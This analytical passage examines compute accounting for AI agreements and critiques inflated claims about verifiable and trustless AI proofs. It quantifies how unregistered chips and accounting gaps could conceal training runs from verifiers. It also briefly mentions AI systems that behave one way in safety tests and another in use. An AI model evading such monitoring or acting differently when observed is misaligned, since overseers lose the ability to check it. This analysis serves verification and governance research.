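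Estimates of how long special hardware would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed chip in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new verification chips to take six to ten years. Much of the difference is because the longer estimate also covers manufacturing, certification and installation across whole data centres. The shorter estimate is more relevant to a pilot project, and the longer one to a treaty that requires every large data centre to take part.

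### Chips that nobody registered

Perfect accounts for 10,000 registered chips reveal nothing about 2,000 others in an unmarked warehouse. At the same speed and utilisation, those 2,000 could perform in a month

2 × 10³ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is slightly more than the unexplained part of the registered chips' work. It would be enough for a model with a trillion weights to write a trillion tokens of training data. The hidden chips would need nearly five months for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If the company could combine their work with the spare capacity on its registered chips, the run would take about two and a half months. To guard against such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for each part of the account than for the whole, for example half the overall limit.

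Two thousand chips are a tiny share of the market. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so a register that covered 99.9% of them would still miss nearly 4,000.

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Very few companies make advanced chips, so new chips are relatively easy to count. Inspectors could then check randomly chosen chips to confirm that each is where its owner says. If 2,000 of four million registered chips had disappeared, about 6,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

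Chips could also report their location by signing a message from a server whose position the verifier knows. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signing key is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But a thief who extracted the key could keep it in the declared city and move the chip elsewhere.

Neither method covers chips that never entered the register. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find or upgrade many of them. Gaming hardware is another gap. Baker and colleagues equate the computing power of 100 high-end gaming GPUs with that of about 33 H100s. At that ratio, roughly 6,000 gaming GPUs would match the 2,000 hidden chips. Their slower connections would make large training runs harder, but better methods for training across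 distant machines are reducing that disadvantage.

Finding a hidden site directly is difficult. Two thousand H100s use about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, as much as an ordinary factory might use. Satellites can look for waste heat, and inspectors can visit suspicious buildings, but Baker and colleagues consider both methods supplementary because an operator could build underground or underwater, or spread the chips over many small sites. Financial records and sales of cooling equipment might provide further clues.

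They put more hope in people reporting a secret project. Such a project needs people to buy the chips, build the site, supply its power and write the software. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and those for the first Gemini models list 1,254. If each of 50 people in a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, compared with 18% for ten people. A government could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little, and AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number who need to know. National intelligence agencies may find what insiders don't report, but other countries can't easily check an agency's claims.

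Because of these weaknesses, an agreement can rule out only secret runs above a certain size. If 2,000 chips could stay hidden for a year, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the gap in the registered chips' accounts would add about 2.3 × 10²⁵. A verifier could then rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations during that year but not one of 10²⁵. The same percentage gap also hides more work as companies grow. For a company with a million chips, a 1% gap equals the full output of 10,000 chips.

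Better algorithms make the problem worse, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect compute accounting to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare for the time when smaller, unmonitored groups of chips can produce similar models.

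## Which claims about verifiable and trustless AI go beyond the proofs?

Companies and researchers often describe a proof about one computation as if it settled a larger question, such as whether an AI system is fair, safe or lawful. Most of these claims contain a true statement but add a conclusion that needs other evidence.

### From a correct computation to a good answer

In a post of 27 May, Lagrange (2025), the company behind DeepProve, said its system lets someone prove that "the output Y came from running the model on input X", which accurately describes a proof of inference. But in the same post, the company promised a way to verify that a model's answers are correct. It also imagined a world in which "credit decisions from banks are proven to be made fairly" and users can trust software to detect deepfakes.

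Suppose a detector recognises 90% of fake videos and labels the other 10% "real". Its operator can prove that the detector produced those wrong labels as easily as it can for the correct ones. A viewer who took the proof as a guarantee that the video is real would become more confident in the detector's mistakes.

Polyhedra's *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that a bank can prove its loan model "treats all applicants fairly" without revealing how it works. On the most charitable reading, this means the bank can prove that the model passes a stated fairness test. But a model can pass one fairness test and fail another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 90 applicants passes a test that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, but fails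 one that requires equal approval rates for all men and all women who apply.

- If the bank approves 45 of each, the approval rates are equal. But it turns away at least 15 men who would have repaid, and lends to at least 15 women who won't.
- If it approves exactly the people who would repay, it turns away no creditworthy applicant. But the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points.

Whichever policy the bank chose, it could prove that its model passes one test, and a critic could truthfully reply that the model fails the other.

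Lagrange's undated documentation for DeepProve makes much broader claims. It lists "Aligned development" and "Safe deployment" among the benefits, and describes safe deployment as preventing "harmful or deceptive AI behavior". The same page warns about AI systems that behave one way in safety tests and another in use. A proof of inference wouldn't expose such a system, because the same committed weights would produce both behaviours.

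The documentation also promises to turn AI from an "opaque black box" into something transparent. A zero-knowledge proof makes the developer's conduct easier to check, which is a kind of transparency. But it keeps the weights secret, and it doesn't explain why a model rejected a loan application, for example.

Attestable, an Israeli startup that also makes proofs of inference, launched in August 2026. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* quotes Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, as saying that AI can do very bad things, but that with the company's technology "we can make sure that we only do good". He was speaking in an interview, and the article describes the product more narrowly. It lets organisations verify which calculations an AI system performs and what information it uses, but someone would still have to decide which calculations do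 good.

People often make a more modest promise, that verifiable inference can ensure a provider runs a certain model instead of a cheaper one (Kind 2025, *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*). The proofs support that claim as long as customers know which commitment belongs to which model.

### From a commitment to the right model and data

Even careful writers sometimes leave out the condition that someone must confirm that the commitment belongs to the named model. Anthropic writes that proofs of inference "solve this problem", where the problem is that users can't check whether a reply came from the model the developer names. The proofs solve most of it, but they don't include that confirmation. Pogorelec describes FlashProve as proving that "one specific language model generated one specific reply", which is right if the "specific" model means the one behind the commitment.

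In DeepProve's documentation, Lagrange offers proof that a system uses "the expected, verified model". Many customers would take "verified" to mean that someone has tested the model. The proof shows only that the weights match a commitment, and anyone can make a commitment to an untested model.

An announcement from Lagrange that Shapefin reposted suggests that DeepProve could help healthcare systems "ensure correct patient data processing" and let banks issue "cryptographic receipts" for AI decisions. A receipt shows what a customer bought and paid, but not whether the goods work. Similarly, if a nurse uploads the wrong patient's blood test, the hospital can prove that the model processed it correctly, but the proof won't reveal the nurse's mistake.

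Lagrange's privacy claim also needs a condition. According to its post, the verifier uses the model's input and output, but the process never reveals the input. Both can be true if the verifier already knows the input or receives only a commitment to it. The verifier can't tell from a commitment whose blood test it refers to, so the laboratory or another signed source has to confirm that.

### What "trustless" means

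In computer security, a trusted party is one that could break a guarantee by being dishonest, so it is better to have fewer trusted parties. A system is trustless towards the prover if a dishonest prover can't get a false statement accepted. This narrow meaning is useful because a customer who checks a sound proof doesn't need to believe that the developer is honest about the computation.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the word roughly in this sense for ZkAudit, their system for proving training runs and audits. They compare it with two older ways to audit a secret model. The developer could show everything to an outside auditor, but the developer and its critics may not agree on one. The two sides could instead compute the audit jointly without sharing their data, but the simpler methods work only if everyone follows the rules. The researchers roughly estimate that a method that works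 even if participants cheat could require 5 petabytes of communication to train an eight-layer image network, costing $450,000 in network fees.

ZkAudit avoids both problems, so "trustless" is fair as a comparison. The paper's stronger phrase, "without any assumptions of trust", is inaccurate. One version of ZkAudit relies on a setup ceremony in which at least one of more than 75 participants must have been honest. Another version needs no ceremony, but both need either a reliable public source of random numbers or a hash function that behaves ideally. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also call the guarantees "unconditional" in a sentence that makes them depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

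Other researchers use the word for weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a method in which the provider sends short fingerprints of the model's internal values. The checker runs the same model and compares the results. Similar values give similar fingerprints, so small rounding differences don't cause a false alarm. The checker doesn't have to trust the provider, but does need the weights and enough computing power to run the model. The evidence that the method catches cheating is experimental, and no soundness theorem covers every possible cheat.

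The JSTprove paper of October 2025 is subtitled "Pioneering Verifiable AI for a Trustless Future". In the introduction, Gold and colleagues write more cautiously that trust is necessary but "no longer sufficient". JSTprove's users had to trust the code of Expander, its underlying proof system, and OtterSec reported a serious flaw in that code in November 2025.

A system can also be trustless for one purpose but not another. In its documentation for DeepProve, Lagrange promises to "replace blind faith with mathematical certainty". To speed up proving, Lagrange can divide the work among computers run by different operators. If the proof system is sound, none of them can forge a result, but the model's developer normally has to trust them to keep its weights secret.

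The broadest claim about trust, and one of the oldest, is that cryptography is "the only mechanism" for keeping powerful algorithms accountable. Fortune (2023) quotes it from a note Shorr wrote before co-founding the proof company Modulus Labs, so it deserves less weight than a claim about a product. Proofs can provide better evidence, but accountability also depends on people who write the tests, investigate complaints and penalise companies that fail.

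### From a benchmark to production

Speed claims often compare one prover with another. In 2025, Lagrange advertised proofs up to 1,000 times faster than "the baseline", while the announcement on Shapefin lists DeepProve as 158 times faster than competing systems. Both figures may be right for different tests, but neither shows how much time proving adds to running a model. Suppose a model writes a reply in one second and a rival system takes 1,000 minutes to prove it. A prover 1,000 times faster would still take a minute, 60 times as long as writing the reply.

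Anthropic instead compares FlashProve with ordinary inference and, as Constantin reports, finds that it takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time. That figure sounds much less impressive, but it is more useful to a buyer.

Sceptics' ratios should be checked just as carefully. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that noze examined, puts the extra computation for proving at around 1,000 times, but its timings for a small network are 0.6 seconds with a proof and 0.008 seconds without, a ratio of 75.

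On 3 June, Lagrange Labs (2026) released DeepProve's code and called the system "production-grade". Over the previous year, it had generated more than 12 million proofs and verified more than 3 million inferences, or about one inference every ten seconds. This is good evidence that the software runs reliably. But the totals don't show how large the models were, and a small classifier's inferences are much easier to prove than a large language model's. The totals are also little evidence of soundness, because generating millions of proofs honestly doesn't test whether the verifier would reject a forged one.

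In their JSTprove paper, Gold and colleagues mention healthcare, finance and cybersecurity as settings that need verifiable AI, but at publication JSTprove supported the four main operations of simple image networks. They acknowledge this by calling such networks "an initial milestone" and referring to "eventual deployment".

Attestable's launch post of 11 August 2026 said practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and added, "We solved it." noze compared this with the company's technical post, which calls the benchmarks "alpha results". Attestable tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that accepts up to 256,000 tokens. The prover accepted 16,000 tokens and rounded the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers.

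The reported performance is still strong. On one H100, the prover handled 53 tokens a second, so a full window would take about five minutes, and checking took less than a second. But the technical post didn't name the proof system or include a soundness analysis, and outsiders had no public code with which to repeat the tests. So at launch, users had to take the company's word that a false proof would fail.

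Anthropic published FlashProve's code and machine-checked security proofs, but made a smaller claim. Constantin quotes the company calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". FAR.AI is similarly cautious in *AViD Workshop 2026*, calling real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

### From one run to every run

"We do not require the parties to trust each other," Bar-On told CTech. "We mathematically prove what everyone does." The first claim matches the narrow meaning of "trustless", but the second is true only of the computations that people choose or are required to submit for proof.

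Attestable initially aims to protect AI companies' models from theft and let the companies prove to others that they maintain security. Requiring a company to prove that every message leaving a server is a genuine model reply would make it harder for an attacker to hide stolen weights in those messages. But if an employee copied the weights to a disk, every later proof would still be valid.

FlashProve's proofs can be overstated in a similar way. Constantin writes that regulators could check "that a provider's chips were serving approved models". The proofs don't show what else those chips did, so the regulator would also need compute accounting. Anthropic itself claims only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

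FAR.AI's workshop account mentions research on proving "the amount of computation used during training". The phrase is accurate for a proved run, but a policymaker could easily take it to include failed runs and the training of teacher models, which such a proof doesn't cover. "The computation in the proved run" would be clearer.

### Claims about compliance

Scaramuzza and colleagues say their framework generates "verifiable cryptographic proof of compliance" and mention the EU's AI Act as an example of the rules companies face. They later claim more modestly that proofs of specific properties can support an assessment of legal compliance. The later claim is better because someone still has to interpret the law and decide whether those properties satisfy it.

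The paper dates enforcement of the Act from June 2024. The European Parliament and the Council signed it that month, but it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. For high-risk systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness, a circuit can compute only part of what the adopted text requires:

| Duty of the provider | What a proof could contribute | What remains to be judged |
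|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | a score on a stated audit set | whether the score is good enough for the system's purpose |
| Data governance | the committed records pass stated checks | whether the data is relevant and representative |
| Record-keeping | a logged output came from the committed model | whether the log is complete |
| Risk management | results of particular tests | whether the provider has identified the foreseeable risks |
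| Human oversight | nothing directly | whether people can understand, override and stop the system |

The adopted text does not let a provider replace these duties with a zero-knowledge proof. A proof could still be useful, because the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A regulator could use the proof to check some of the provider's figures without seeing the weights. Legislators can change the duties and their starting dates, so any certificate should name the version of the law it refers to.

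*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (unrelated to the company Attestable), says users can verify that they are dealing with a "compliant AI model". The method uses hardware attestation and runs a benchmark inside a protected processor, so users can check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. Whether passing the benchmark amounts to compliance depends on what the law or contract requires.

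In the announcement about DeepProve and Google's Gemma 3, Lagrange's Hishon-Rezaizadeh says "compliance keeps pace with model upgrades". The work shows that Lagrange's prover can handle a newer model, but an upgraded model still needs a new commitment and new tests, and it may fail tests that the old one passed.

Flux Point Studios markets proofs of inference as evidence for audits under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The company says these audits require "demonstrable AI decision records", and a proof could be a particularly reliable record of one decision. But the standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how staff deal with problems. An organisation could have a valid proof for every decision and still manage its systems badly.

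### Rewriting "cryptographically certified safe"

Suppose a developer advertises a language model as "cryptographically certified safe" because it has proved that the model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with making weapons. The advertisement needs four changes:

1. Replace "safe" with the test result.
2. Identify the model by its commitment, and mention that the test used a rounded version.
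3. Replace "certified" with the name of whoever chose the requests, and explain how and when they did so.
4. Use "proved" only for the computation.

The corrected sentence could read:

> The developer has proved that the rounded model behind commitment C, published on 1 December 2026, refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with making weapons. The auditor drew these requests at random from its own collection on 2 December, and version 4 of the auditor's scoring program counted the refusals.

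The auditor could add, with 95% confidence, that the model would comply with fewer than about 1.7% of the requests in the whole collection. This estimate comes from statistics and assumes that the auditor drew the requests at random.

Anyone who relies on the corrected claim still has to trust several parties:

- **The auditor** must have collected realistic requests, kept them secret until the developer published C, and written a program that recognises refusals.
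- **The keeper of the public register** must have recorded the correct date for C and listed any other versions the developer submitted.
- **The designers and programmers of the proof system** must have included every necessary check in the circuit and the verifier.
- **The cryptographers who recommended its hash function** must be right that nobody can feasibly break it. If the system uses a trusted setup, at least one participant must also have destroyed their secret.
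- **The service provider** must use the model behind C, with the same instructions and filters as in the test, for every reply that comes without a proof.

The provider is often the developer, so customers may still have to trust the developer about the service, but not about the 990 refusals. A product page could fairly use a shorter version: "This model refused 99% of an outside auditor's requests for help with weapons, and anyone can check the proof of this score."
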